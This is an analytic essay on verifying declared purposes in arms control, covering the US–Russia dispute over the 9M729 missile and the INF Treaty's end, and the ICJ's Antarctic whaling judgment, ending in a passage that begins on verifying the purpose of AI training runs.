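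Hoffmann's method also implies that the older 9M728 could fly well beyond 500 km. Even if the whole extra 53 cm of the 9M729 held fuel, so that the 9M728 had about 100 litres less, his other figures would still give the 9M728 a range of more than 1,300 km. Hoffmann accepts that the older missile may have been illegal too, and suggests that it escaped controversy because Russia never tested it beyond 500 km. But the treaty banned cruise missiles based on how far they could fly, even if they had never flown that far. Either the United States overlooked a second forbidden missile, or it had reason to think that the 9M728 carried less fuel than its size allows, or in practice it accused Russia only where it had seen a long flight. The last explanation seems the most likely, given how much the American case relied on flight tests.

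Many news reports give a much higher range of 2,500 km, often citing the CSIS database. CSIS took the figure from a 2017 report by the US Air Force's intelligence centre for air and space, and notes that a "corrected" edition of that report removed the entry for the ground-launched version. The Air Force may have removed it to protect secrets rather than because the number was wrong. But news reports that rely on this one withdrawn entry do not independently confirm the figure.

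While the treaty was in force, open sources could show that the range Russia claimed was implausible, but they could not confirm the test history that Coats described, as Hoffmann himself says. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States had given Russia the coordinates of the tests and other details, but the public had no flight path, date or distance to check. Coats complained that Russia kept asking for more information to learn how the Americans had detected the violation. This was a real reason for secrecy, since a published flight record can reveal which sensors tracked the missile, but it left outsiders to judge the American account largely on trust.

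### Evidence from the war in Ukraine

According to Ukrainian officials, Russia began using the missile regularly in its war against Ukraine in August 2025. The INF Treaty had ended six years earlier, so the launches broke no INF obligation, but they provided new evidence of what the missile could do. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) reported that Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, had confirmed its use. A second senior Ukrainian official, whom Reuters did not name, said Russia had launched the missile 23 times since 21 August and twice in 2022. TWZ's *Russia’s Treaty-Busting Screwdriver Cruise Missile Used Against Ukraine* noted that it was unclear whether the two 2022 launches were in combat.

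The most useful case is an attack on 5 October 2025, when a missile hit a house in Lapaiivka, a village near Lviv in western Ukraine. Reuters reported that the village is more than 600 km from Russian territory, and a military source said the missile had flown over 1,200 km. Reuters reviewed pictures of the debris, which showed two fragments marked 9M729. Jeffrey Lewis, a missile specialist at Middlebury College, examined the images with other analysts and found that a tube, the engine and the engine panels were consistent with what they expected of a 9M729.

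More evidence followed in February 2026, when *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse* (Balmforth, 2026) described ten images of fragments that Ukrainian law enforcement sources said they had recovered in four western regions. Lewis again thought the images appeared to show the 9M729, and analysts at Janes, a British defence intelligence company, judged this highly likely. A Reuters reporter saw a marked fragment in person. The Ukrainian prosecutor's office said the house in Lapaiivka was more than 1,200 km from the missile's launch point, and one of the law enforcement sources reported at least four further launches on 17 February.

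Almost all of this came from Ukrainian officials, who had an interest in publicising it. Sybiha used it to call for more pressure on Moscow, and Ukraine was asking Washington for long-range Tomahawk missiles. Balmforth wrote that Reuters could not verify where or when the photographs were taken, and the Russian defence ministry did not respond to requests for comment. But two groups of outside specialists supported the identification of the debris, so the account is unlikely to be a simple invention.

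The distance is less certain than the identity of the missile. No one has published the radar track behind the figure of 1,200 km. Lapaiivka's location provides a rougher check, because even by the most direct route, a missile launched from Russia would have had to fly over 600 km to reach the village. This check holds only if the debris came from Lapaiivka and the launcher was in Russia. Belarus is much closer to Lviv, but a launch from there would contradict the prosecutors' distance, and the Ukrainian officials did not allege one.

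A long flight in 2025 also doesn't strictly prove what the missile could do before the treaty ended in August 2019, because Russia was free to enlarge the fuel tank afterwards. One of the photographed fragments has the serial number 0274, while CSIS reports that Russia had made fewer than 100 of the missiles by December 2018. If Novator numbers its missiles in order and the number belongs to the whole missile rather than a part, this one was built after December 2018, and perhaps after the treaty ended.

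A major redesign is still a less plausible explanation than the American one. Russia would have had to build a short-range missile that looked like a long-range one, accept years of accusations over it, and then more than double its range while keeping its name. The combat reports are consistent with the tests Coats described in 2018 and with Hoffmann's estimate from the missile's dimensions. Together, this evidence makes it very likely that the 9M729 could fly well beyond 500 km while the treaty was in force.

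Debris could make this more certain. Bossi (2026), in *Ukraine*, reported apparent wreckage of another 9M729 after the heavy strikes on Kyiv in late May 2026, and Lewis was surprised that Russia would let foreign experts study such fragments. If investigators recovered enough of a tank and engine, they could measure the two parts whose size and performance Russia had asked visitors to take on trust in 2019. A missile produced before August 2019 would be especially useful because its tank would show what Russia had built while the limit still applied.

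## How the 9M729 dispute was handled until the INF Treaty ended

American officials first raised the missile with Russia in May 2013. Their evidence was secret intelligence, and nobody had debris to examine or a published length from which to calculate the missile's range. The United States had to decide how much of the intelligence to show Russia, American allies and the public.

By then the Americans had known about the tests for roughly five years. According to the Congressional Research Service, Rose Gottemoeller, the under secretary of state for arms control, told Congress in 2015 that Russia had begun testing a cruise missile in 2008. She said the United States learned only "later in the test series" that it was ground-launched. Until then, as far as the United States knew, it might have been a missile for ships or aircraft, which the treaty allowed Russia to test from land. This exception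 therefore delayed the accusation.

The Obama administration reportedly told Congress about its concerns over Russia's compliance with the INF Treaty in late 2011, but waited until 2013 to confront Russia and until January 2014 to brief NATO. Senators Roger Wicker and Kelly Ayotte asked whether officials had kept quiet to protect New START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the Senate debated in 2010. The Congressional Research Service suggests, more charitably, that analysts needed to see more than a few launches before they could be confident.

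### An unnamed missile

In July 2014 the State Department published its finding that Russia had tested a banned ground-launched cruise missile. President Obama wrote to President Putin about it, and Secretary of State John Kerry telephoned his Russian counterpart. The published finding did not name the missile or describe any evidence. Russia had already answered that it had "investigated the matter" and considered the case closed.

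Outside analysts had to guess which missile Washington meant, and the candidates had very different implications. If Russia had fired a naval missile from the wrong kind of launcher, it might have made a technical mistake that it could easily correct. If the missile was the 9M728, Russia was already fielding an illegal weapon with its army. A third candidate, the RS-26 ballistic missile, had once flown about 5,800 km, which probably put it outside the treaty. American officials ruled out these candidates over the next few years and released other details in stages.

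| Date | What the United States made public |
|---|---|
| July 2014 | Russia had tested a banned ground-launched cruise missile |
| 2017 | Washington had given Russia the designator of the launcher's chassis, the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of tests |
| November 2017 | Russia's own name for the missile, 9M729 |
| November 2018 | Russia had split the tests between a fixed and a mobile launcher |

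The public learned in 2017 that Russia had received the coordinates, but not what they were. CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* reports that Christopher Ford, a National Security Council official, named the missile in a speech in Washington on 29 November. The United States still did not release the flight records or explain how it had obtained them.

This secrecy let Russian diplomats say for more than four years that they did not know which missile the Americans were talking about. Outsiders could not judge that claim in 2014, but it became very hard to believe once Moscow had the chassis designator and the manufacturers' names. In March 2017 the head of Novator mentioned the 9M729's successful tests at an anniversary ceremony, according to the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements*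 (2019). But Washington had not yet published the missile's name, so few people would have connected his remark with the accusation.

Podvig thought the naming mattered little. In a post that PONARS Eurasia republished, he pointed out that someone had leaked the designation to Jeffrey Lewis in 2015 and that outsiders could learn almost nothing from a designation alone. The designation indeed didn't reveal the missile's range, but it ended the argument over which missile was in question. Russia then acknowledged the 9M729 and argued about how far it could fly, which was the question that mattered under the treaty. Ryabkov (2019) claimed in *Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov’s opening remarks at the briefing* that Russia had "never hidden" the missile's existence, but this ignored the years before Russia acknowledged it.

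### The evidence Washington would not give

In November 2018, according to TASS's *US provides no objective data on Russia’s alleged breach of INF Treaty* (2018), Ryabkov said Russia could not investigate until the Americans identified the missile, specified the test launches, and presented the objective data from which they had concluded that it flew too far. He called the data the most important of the three. By the American account, Washington had already met the first two demands. The third was for the data most likely to reveal which sensors had tracked the flights.

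The United States and Russia each suspected the other of using such requests to spy. Moscow accused the United States of inventing the charge to learn more about Russian missile development, according to The War Zone's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims*. Both suspicions were reasonable, and each government could use its own as an excuse to disclose less.

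The private talks were slightly more substantive than the public exchanges. TASS's *Diplomat says Russia got no response from US over INF Treaty talks* reports Ryabkov as saying that Russian experts had told the Americans they were wrong about the duration of the 9M729's tests and the types of launcher used. He said the experts had also pointed out that many other missile launches had taken place in the same area of the Kapustin Yar range. This objection was substantive because the American case depended on the same missile having flown from both launchers, but Russia published no launch records to support it.

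According to Ryabkov, whose remark Podvig noted on his blog Russian Forces (2018), the Americans had at one point suggested that the tests stayed within the limit only because the missile was not fully fuelled. Russia replied by describing features of the fuel system that supposedly made this impossible. If his account is accurate, the experts had at least reached the right technical question, though the Americans had no way to check Russia's answer.

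The State Department released the fullest written version of the American case on 22 August 2019 (Bugos, 2019, *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*). The treaty had ended twenty days earlier, so the release came too late to influence the outcome.

### Thirty meetings and no inspectors

According to the U.S. State Department, American officials raised the missile with senior Russian officials more than thirty times after May 2013. Specialists met only six times, in four bilateral meetings (September 2014, April 2015, June 2018 and January 2019) and two sessions of the Special Verification Commission (November 2016 and December 2017). The first meeting took place sixteen months after the initial complaint. By the time the commission first met, Russia had completed the test programme and was about to deploy the missile.

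The commission had not met since October 2003. Topychkanov and Davis, in *Russian–United States nuclear arms control and disarmament*, count 31 meetings in all, none of them in 2019, when the treaty was collapsing. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine attended the two late sessions because they had inherited treaty obligations from the Soviet Union. Their presence did not make the commission neutral, because Ukraine had been in conflict with Russia since 2014. In December 2017 the participants agreed that the treaty was important and that they would work to preserve it, but Russia still denied that the missile had flown farther than the treaty allowed.

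Extending the treaty's inspections beyond 2001, when they ended, would probably not have settled the dispute. The inspections covered bases and support facilities on an agreed list, and permanent monitors stood outside only one factory in each country. Inspectors had no general right to visit a suspicious test site or take apart a new missile.

Different verification rights might have helped a good deal. The treaty required advance notice of research booster launches. A similar rule for cruise missiles fired from land would have made Russia declare, before each long flight, which missile it was testing and that the missile was for ships or aircraft. Inspectors could then have measured and tagged examples of that missile. If the same type later appeared on a lorry, the declaration would have been evidence against Russia. Russia could still have concealed a missile or given it a false name,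 but it would have had to do so repeatedly and under inspection.

Inspections would also have given both governments the same evidence. An accuser can show allies an inspector's measurement of a missile without revealing a secret sensor, and the accused can challenge the measurement itself. In the 9M729 dispute, almost everything the Americans knew came from sources they wanted to protect.

### Allies and other judges

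NATO's members gradually came to support the American finding. In December 2017 they asked Russia to address the concerns "in a substantial and transparent way". At their July 2018 summit they said that, without a credible Russian answer, "the most plausible assessment" was that Russia had broken the treaty. On 4 December 2018 they said they strongly supported the finding that Russia was in material breach.

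The U.S. State Department says that it shared available intelligence with allies throughout 2018, and a senior American team briefed NATO that October. The allies therefore saw more than the public did, which makes their agreement meaningful evidence. But the last step, their backing of the finding, came six weeks after President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. Topychkanov and Davis report that European governments persuaded Washington to give Russia another sixty days. The allies may have backed the finding partly in exchange for that delay and partly to keep the alliance together.

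Governments outside the alliance were less willing to take sides. In December 2018 Russia put a resolution on the treaty to the United Nations General Assembly, where it failed by 46 votes to 43, with 78 abstentions. Some of the abstaining states may have wanted to avoid a quarrel between nuclear powers, but they also had little public evidence to judge by.

Podvig remained sceptical. He believed that the United States had solid intelligence about the missile's capability and might even have its blueprints, but he called the evidence of a violation "not particularly strong" and thought that any violation was too minor to justify ending the treaty. He distrusted a Pentagon statement that the missile had flown well beyond the limit, and supposed that the charge rested on its estimated capability. On 30 November 2018, apparently after Podvig had written this, Coats gave his account of the long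 flights. For those who believed Coats, this answered part of Podvig's objection. It did not resolve another objection, which Podvig had passed on from a colleague, that intelligence cannot serve as proof for the purposes of the treaty.

### Russia's counter-charges

Moscow responded with three accusations about American weapons: the missiles used as targets in missile-defence tests, armed drones, and launchers at missile-defence sites in Europe. The Soviet Union had used the same tactic when it answered the Krasnoyarsk charge by complaining about American radars. The tactic doesn't make the accusations baseless, and some were weaker than others.

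The target missiles were the easiest to defend. One of them, the Hera, used motors from retired long-range missiles and flew about 1,000 km. Russia said such targets had the characteristics of banned missiles. The United States replied that the treaty expressly allowed older booster stages for research and development, and that it had never tested the targets to deliver weapons. An outsider can check much of this, because a target flies towards an interceptor at a test range and carries no warhead. Russia also complained that some targets might contain guidance parts from eliminated Pershing missiles, but the treaty let countries remove those parts before destroying a missile and reuse them.

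The treaty's wording gave more support to the complaint about drones. It defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that flies by aerodynamic lift for most of its path, and it banned ground-launched ones that delivered weapons over the prohibited ranges. An armed drone arguably fits that definition. American officials answered that a pilot flies a drone from the ground, and that it takes off, releases its weapons and returns like an aircraft. The Congressional Research Service sets out these differences, but the definition has no exemption for vehicles that return. The negotiators were thinking of missiles, and a sensible reading would probably exclude drones, but the United States was relying more on the rule's purpose than on its wording.

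Russia's most serious counter-charge concerned the Mk 41, a vertical launch system that American warships use to fire interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States had put a land-based version at its missile-defence site in Romania, which became operational in May 2016, and was building another site in Poland. Russia argued that the treaty banned land-based launchers able to fire Tomahawks.

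Washington gave a legal answer and a technical one. The legal answer was that the treaty covered a launcher only if it was for ground-launched cruise missiles, and the United States had never fired or deployed one from these launchers. The Congressional Research Service accepts this reading but calls the definitions "somewhat circular", because a missile counts as ground-launched if it has flown from a ground launcher, and a launcher counts as a ground launcher for such missiles if it has fired one. On this reading, a country could build such a launcher without violating the treaty until it used it.

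On technical grounds, the United States answered that the European version of the launcher shared some structural parts with the naval one but lacked the software, fire-control hardware and other equipment needed to fire a Tomahawk. Russia could not check the software by satellite. Some earlier treaties had required systems with different purposes to look different in ways connected with their function, but the INF Treaty did not. So the United States was asking Russia to trust its description of the launcher's contents, much as Russia was asking the United States to trust its account of the 9M729's fuel tank.

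On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a version of the Tomahawk from a Mk 41 launcher on San Nicolas Island, off California. The missile flew more than 500 km. The Federation of American Scientists called it "crudely-fashioned" and noted that the test would certainly have broken the treaty. The Pentagon confirmed that it had used a Mk 41 but said the system was not the one in Romania and Poland.

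The test showed that a Mk 41 could launch a cruise missile from land, which supported Russia's general point. It did not show that the launchers in Romania had the necessary software and equipment, or how quickly American crews could have installed them. It also did not retroactively make those launchers violations, since they had not fired a cruise missile while the treaty was in force. The same test in July would have broken the treaty and raised the much harder question of whether the European launchers were of the same type under the treaty's type rule.

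### Display or destruction

In December 2018 Russia said it would not let the United States inspect the 9M729, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile* (2018). A month later, in Geneva, Russia offered to display the missile and show that it could not fly far enough to violate the treaty. In return, the United States would show that its launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. Interfax's *Russia offered to display 9M729 missile, brief U.S. on it* reports that Ryabkov described Russia's part of the offer as "unprecedented openness" that the treaty did not require.

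The United States rejected the exchange and insisted that Russia destroy every 9M729, its launchers and its support equipment. Destruction had a clear advantage over a display, because inspectors can count destroyed missiles without establishing how far they could have flown. It was also the remedy Moscow was most likely to reject. TASS reported Ryabkov as saying that Russia could not even discuss it because, in Russia's view, the treaty did not apply to the missile.

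The launchers made destruction even harder. Podvig read Ryabkov's remarks as confirming that the Americans believed Russia had tested the 9M729 from the ordinary Iskander-M launcher. If it had, the type rule could have required Russia to scrap a large part of its short-range missile force along with the 9M729, making a return to compliance extremely difficult. Russia displayed the missile with a separate launcher, and a settlement might have accepted that distinction, but the two sides never got far enough to negotiate over it.

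An exchange with real inspections might have been worth trying. Russia could have let Americans choose and test a missile, and the United States could have let Russians examine the cells and control equipment in Romania. Neither government offered that much in January. Russia's proposal would have kept the evidence about its missile under Russian control, and the United States treated the finding as settled. The Congressional Research Service had earlier suggested that Washington might benefit politically from doing more about the Mk 41 concern, even though it was not legally required to. Doing so would also have deprived Moscow of its best counter-charge.

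### Pressure and withdrawal

Exposure may have delayed the missile's deployment for a while. In December 2015 Gottemoeller told Congress that Russia had not begun to deploy it because doing so would confirm the violation to the world. Russia deployed the missile a year later, as General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed in March 2017. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Must Immediately Resolve INF Treaty Noncompliance Issue* (2017) called the first press report of the deployment "extremely troubling", so the charge worried supporters of the treaty as well as its opponents.

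The Trump administration announced a new strategy in December 2017. Under it, the United States restricted exports to Novator and to Titan, a second company linked to the missile, and began research on its own ground-launched missile, which the treaty permitted as long as nobody produced or flight-tested one. Officials said they would end both measures if Russia complied. They described the treaty as a pillar of international security and were working on a possible negotiated solution to the dispute.

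On 20 October 2018 Trump announced that he would end the treaty, citing China's missiles as well as Russia's violation. China had never been a party to the treaty, so its missiles would have remained a reason to leave whatever Russia did about the 9M729. Russia also objected to being barred from missiles that its neighbours possessed. According to the U.S. State Department, its defence minister had told the Americans in 2004 that Russia wanted to leave, and in 2007 proposed that both countries withdraw together, but Washington declined. Coats thought that Russia stayed in the treaty to keep the United States constrained while it built the missile. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* concludes that neither government made a serious effort to save the treaty after Trump's announcement.

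On 4 December 2018, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach of the treaty and said that the United States would suspend its obligations in sixty days. The United States did so on 2 February 2019 and, the same day, gave six months' notice under the treaty's withdrawal clause. Russia could not block the withdrawal by disputing the missile's range because withdrawal, unlike suspension, did not depend on the accusation being true.

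Ryabkov had argued in December that the treaty could not legally be suspended. The Vienna Convention does allow suspension for a material breach. Putin announced Russia's own suspension on 2 February and confirmed it by decree a month later. Military chiefs met in Vienna in March, Pompeo visited Putin in Sochi in May, and the two arms control delegations met in Prague in June. None of the talks made progress, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

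Ryabkov blamed the United States entirely, saying it had used the missile as cover for a decision to escape the treaty's limits. The speed of the August test and the references to China make it plausible that by late 2018 Washington wanted to leave the treaty, but they don't show that it invented the charge. An administration committed to the treaty had first made that charge more than five years before the test.

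### From moratorium to deployment

After the treaty ended, Russia promised not to deploy ground-launched missiles of the formerly banned ranges in any region unless the United States did so there. In September 2019 Putin invited NATO countries to make the same commitment. NATO said the offer was not credible because Russia had already deployed the 9M729, although France saw it as a possible basis for discussion, according to Topychkanov and Davis. Since Russia denied that the 9M729 had such a range, it could keep the missile in service without admitting that it had broken its promise.

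Proposals for mutual inspection returned after the treaty had ended. In October 2020 Putin offered to keep the 9M729 out of European Russia and proposed that each side check the other's sites, including the Mk 41 launchers in Europe and Russian bases in the Kaliningrad region. In January 2022, a month before Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States offered to let Russia confirm that there were no Tomahawks at the sites in Romania and Poland if Americans could make similar checks at two Russian missile bases of their choosing.

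The United States developed a ground launcher called Typhon, based on the Mk 41 and able to fire Tomahawks, and sent it to the Philippines in April 2024. On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry cited American deployments in Europe and Asia and said Russia no longer considered itself bound by its moratorium. The run of 9M729 launches against Ukraine that a Ukrainian official described to Reuters began seventeen days later.

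By then Russia had also fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, first at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. At the end of 2025 it announced that an Oreshnik unit had entered service in Belarus, which is the latest event in the chronology in Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*. Russian officials openly describe the Oreshnik as an intermediate-range missile, and no treaty now gives them a reason to claim a shorter range.

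## How a court tested a declared purpose in the Antarctic whaling case

The International Court of Justice in The Hague, which hears disputes between states, has examined a declared purpose in a case about whaling. No judge ruled on the Krasnoyarsk radar or the 9M729 missile. Japan said it was killing whales in the Antarctic for scientific research, which a treaty allowed. Australia said the research was a cover for commercial whaling, which the treaty had stopped. The court's judgment, *Whaling in the Antarctic* (31 March 2014), records the test that its sixteen judges applied and the evidence they heard.

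The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling (1946) sets catch limits in an annex that member states can amend through the International Whaling Commission. In 1982 they set the limit for commercial whaling at zero. Japan objected, which exempted it, but withdrew the objection in 1986. The ban took effect for Japan after the 1986–87 season, and in the next season Japan began a research programme called JARPA, which killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years.

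JARPA relied on a purpose exception in Article VIII of the Convention. Any member government may give its own nationals a permit to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers and on whatever conditions it "thinks fit". A scientific committee reviews the plans first but cannot stop them. The article also allows the permit holder to sell the meat, so a research programme and a commercial hunt can look much the same to an outside observer. Like the ABM Treaty's exception for space-tracking radars, Article VIII has no visible condition that would distinguish research from commercial whaling.

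In 2005 Japan replaced JARPA with a larger programme, JARPA II. Its declared objectives were to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model how whale species compete for food, study how the populations divide into separate stocks, and improve the rules for managing minke whales. Australia sued in May 2010. Both countries had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, so Australia did not need Japan's agreement to bring the case. Japan argued that the case fell under an exception in Australia's acceptance for disputes about maritime boundaries, but the judges unanimously disagreed.

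### The test

Japan first argued that the Court could overturn a permit only if the decision to grant it was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or made in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings, it accepted that the decision had to be "objectively reasonable". The Court agreed that the standard was objective, and held that the purpose of the whaling could not depend simply on the issuing government's view of it.

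The Court then split the treaty's phrase into two parts and first asked whether JARPA II involved scientific research. Australia had proposed four criteria for research: a defined question, suitable methods (which meant killing whales only if nothing else would work), peer review, and no harm to whale stocks. The Court thought these mostly described good research, and it declined to adopt them or to write its own definition. It found that JARPA II did involve scientific research because its scientists collected and analysed data systematically.

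The second part was whether the killing was "for purposes of" that research. To answer it, the Court asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. The Court did not judge whether the objectives Japan had chosen were important or whether JARPA II was the best way to pursue them. But it expected Japan, which had issued the permits, to explain why research with those objectives required this much killing.

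Australia had also collected remarks by Japanese officials, one of whom had said in 1983 that the aim was "to ensure that our whaling can continue in some form or another". The Court did not rest its finding on such remarks. Governments often have several goals, and an official who wants to save whaling jobs may still approve a genuine research programme. However, the other goals could not justify killing any extra whales, because the research objectives had to be sufficient by themselves. Japan could sell the meat, but it could not raise money for the research by killing more whales than the research reasonably needed.

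### How many whales the research needed

JARPA II's plan called for killing 850 minke whales a year, plus or minus 10 percent, about twice as many as JARPA had taken in its last years. It also called for killing 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year, neither of which JARPA had killed. Japan said the new objectives required the increase, especially the goal of modeling competition between species.

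The planners calculated how many whales they needed to detect slow trends, such as a change in the share of mature females that were pregnant. The answer depended on how small a change they wanted to detect and how long they were prepared to wait. These are some of the plan's own figures for minke whales, assuming that 90 percent of mature females were pregnant at the start:

| Rate of change to detect | Whales a year, over 6 years | Whales a year, over 12 years |
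|---|---|---|
| −1% | 1,617 | 213 |
| −1.5% | 663 | 87 |
| −2% | 348 | 45 |

The large effect of the waiting time follows from ordinary statistics. Over twice the period a steady trend produces twice the total change, which scientists can detect with about a quarter as many whales. They can also spread those whales over twice as many years:

¼ × ½ = ⅛

663 ÷ 8 ≈ 83

This is close to the plan's figure of 87. Nobody disputed the equation, but a planner could justify almost any catch by choosing the inputs. For minke whales, the planners chose a six-year period and looked for a change of between 1 and 1.5 percent in the pregnancy rate. They made similar choices for the other measurements, and the results consistently supported a total of about 850. In the plan, they gave reasons for their chosen rate of change in only one of six cases. Australia said that Japan had started with 850 and worked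 backwards. The Court did not treat this as proved, but it found that the missing explanations supported Australia's claim.

Japan's reasons for choosing six years also changed. In its written case, it said it needed at least three measurements from each research area. At the hearings, it first said six years matched the programme's own review, then withdrew this and said six years matched the review period of the Commission's procedure for setting catch limits.

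The plan's figures for the larger whales weakened Japan's case even more. The planners used a 12-year period for these species, so the results would come long after the programme's first review at six years, even though the programme was supposed to compare all three species. They calculated that they needed at least 131 whales of each larger species a year to detect one important change, in the age of sexual maturity, but they asked for only 50 of each. Japan was therefore planning to kill too few fin whales and humpbacks for the research that was its main reason for killing more minkes. This is the most convincing part of the judgment, because the judges did not have to choose between scientists' opinions.

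### What the programme did

The actual catches differed greatly from the plan.

| Species | Planned catch a year | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Minke | 850, give or take 10% | 853 in the first season, 103 in 2012–13, about 450 a year on average |
| Fin | 10 for two seasons, then 50 | 18 in the first seven seasons together |
| Humpback | None for two seasons, then 50 | None |

Japan blamed the shortfall in its catch on a fire aboard its main ship and sabotage by anti-whaling activists. The Court accepted that sabotage might explain part of it, but noted that the minke catch had already fallen to 505 and 551 in the two seasons before the incidents Japan described. Japan's ship could not haul larger fin whales aboard, and Japan had spared the humpbacks at the request of the Commission's chair, a diplomatic reason rather than a scientific one.

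Japan's small catch weakened its case, even though Australia wanted it to kill fewer whales. Japan never revised its objectives or targets, and it told the Court that smaller samples could still give useful results if the research took longer or was less precise. That made it harder to see why Japan had needed 850 whales.

The Court accepted that some of the data, such as stomach contents, could come only from dead whales. It still expected Japan to have considered whether methods such as biopsies and satellite tags could replace some of the killing. When a judge asked what analysis Japan had done before setting its targets, Japan referred to two documents: a one-page summary of a disagreement among scientists in 1997, and an unpublished 2007 paper about the earlier programme, which said that lethal methods were "more desirable" because they could recover the cost of the research.

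The timetable suggested that Japan wanted to avoid a gap in whaling. It launched JARPA II in November 2005, a year before the Commission's scientists held their final review of JARPA, and gave the new programme no end date. The Court thought a research programme should have had a time frame with intermediate targets. By the time of the judgment, JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minke whales, and Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers. One used data from seven whales and the other from two, and neither addressed the programme's objectives.

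### How the experts were questioned

Each country chose its own experts, who submitted written statements before the 2013 hearings. In court, each side's lawyers examined their own experts and cross-examined the other side's, and several judges asked questions. Australia called Marc Mangel, a mathematical biologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Nick Gales, the chief scientist of its Antarctic programme. Japan called Lars Walløe, an adviser to the Norwegian government on marine mammals. None of the scientists who had designed JARPA II testified before the Court.

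Walløe supported the programme's value and thought that 850 minke whales was about the right number, though he did not give the Court his calculations. But he called the six-year period "arbitrary" and the fin whale proposal "not very well conceived", since most fin whales lived north of the research area. He said that Japanese scientists had not always explained their sample sizes clearly, and he had the impression that funding needs had influenced the sizes. These admissions were especially useful to the judges because Walløe was Japan's own witness, so the judges could rely on them without choosing between rival experts.

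The Court rejected the four criteria for science that Mangel had supplied, so Australia lost the argument about what counts as science but still won the case. Gales explained in the Australian Antarctic Program's *The laws of whaling* that the Court looked instead at whether the programme's design and implementation fitted its objectives. Mangel's more specific evidence, that a smaller catch would give nearly the same accuracy, went unanswered.

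### The vote and the dissents

The Court found by twelve votes to four that the permits did not fall under Article VIII and that Japan had broken the zero catch limit and two other restrictions. It ordered Japan to revoke the JARPA II permits and grant no more. It also found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had followed the procedure for submitting its plan for review.

The Court ruled against JARPA II without deciding whether it was commercial whaling. It read the treaty as forbidding all whaling except research and traditional subsistence hunting by indigenous peoples, so once it found that the research exception did not apply, it did not need to identify the programme's real purpose. Judge Bennouna thought the Court had to decide whether the whaling was commercial, and concluded that it was not (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Bennouna*, 2014).

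The Japanese judge, Hisashi Owada, made the fullest case against the test in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Owada* (2014). He argued that a court must presume a state's good faith and is not qualified to assess the design of research. In his view, judges should ask only whether coherent reasoning and respectable scientific opinion supported the programme. He also objected that the majority had made Japan prove its programme reasonable, when Australia should have had to prove it unreasonable.

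His last objection has some force. The Court concluded that the evidence did "not establish" that the programme was reasonable, and it admitted that poor explanations do not prove poor science. An honest government with careless planners could fail this test. But only Japan knew why its planners had chosen six years and 850 whales, and it had years to explain. If Australia had carried the whole burden of proof, Japan could have gained by explaining less.

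Yusuf (2014), in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf*, called it paradoxical to say that a programme was scientific research but not for purposes of scientific research. But a programme can do scientific research while killing some of its whales for another purpose. Yusuf also noted that the Commission's scientific committee had recommended using JARPA II data in its own work. This is good evidence that the programme produced some science, as the majority accepted, but it doesn't show that the science required killing 850 whales a year.

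Abraham (2014), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Abraham*, held that the words "for purposes of" require a court to examine the aims a state is actually pursuing, and he saw no manifest mismatch between JARPA II's stated aims and its methods. The majority paid more attention to aims than its test implies. It quoted the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency, who had said in 2012 that the programme was "necessary to achieve a stable supply of minke whale meat". Formally, the majority used the quotation only to answer Japan's argument that research whalers, unlike commercial ones, also take species of little commercial value. But the quotation probably also made the gaps in the plan look more suspicious.

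### What Japan did next

Japan ended JARPA II and killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. It then designed a new programme, NEWREP-A, which the Fisheries Agency of Japan described as consistent with the judgment. The 12-year plan called for killing 333 minke whales a year and no fin whales or humpbacks. The minke target was well under half of JARPA II's 850, but more than three times the 103 caught in 2012–13. The judgment therefore reduced the planned killing, but Japan also learned from it what a defensible plan should contain. Völkerrechtsblog (2015), a blog on international law, treated Owada's dissent as the "unofficial Japanese understanding" of the case.

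In October 2015, shortly before the new hunt began, Japan excluded disputes about the living resources of the sea from its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. Australia could no longer bring a similar case there without Japan's agreement. In 2019 Japan left the Convention, stopped whaling in the Antarctic and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

### What the radar and missile disputes lacked

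The judges could apply their test because Japan had published a plan with objectives, methods and numbers, and had reported what its ships caught. They could compare the programme with its declared purpose without searching a ship or relying on secret intelligence. Japan had also agreed in advance to let the Court decide. Even so, the case took almost four years, and the whaling continued during that time.

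The United States used a similar method in its argument about Krasnoyarsk, comparing the radar's position, direction and tilt with the needs of space tracking. But the Soviet Union had published no plan stating which satellites the radar would follow, how often, and why this required such a large antenna at that site. Such a plan would have let outsiders calculate how well the radar suited its declared purpose. The two governments also had no judge to rule on their dispute. The Soviet Union had never accepted the Court's general jurisdiction, and the United States ended its own acceptance in 1986.

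The test would have been less useful in the 9M729 dispute, because a missile's range does not depend on whether its design suits a stated objective. It might have helped with the narrower question of whether the long flights from a fixed launcher were really for a naval missile, but Russia published no test plan or complete launch records to compare with that explanation. Russia had also not agreed to have a court decide the dispute. A court would have needed the American flight data too, which the United States could not have used as evidence without showing it to Russia.

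## What could show the purpose of an AI training run

No treaty in force limits AI training runs, so no government has yet had to convince an inspector that a run was for medicine rather than weapons. AI diplomacy became much busier in autumn 2026, but it concerned incidents, military decisions and general principles.

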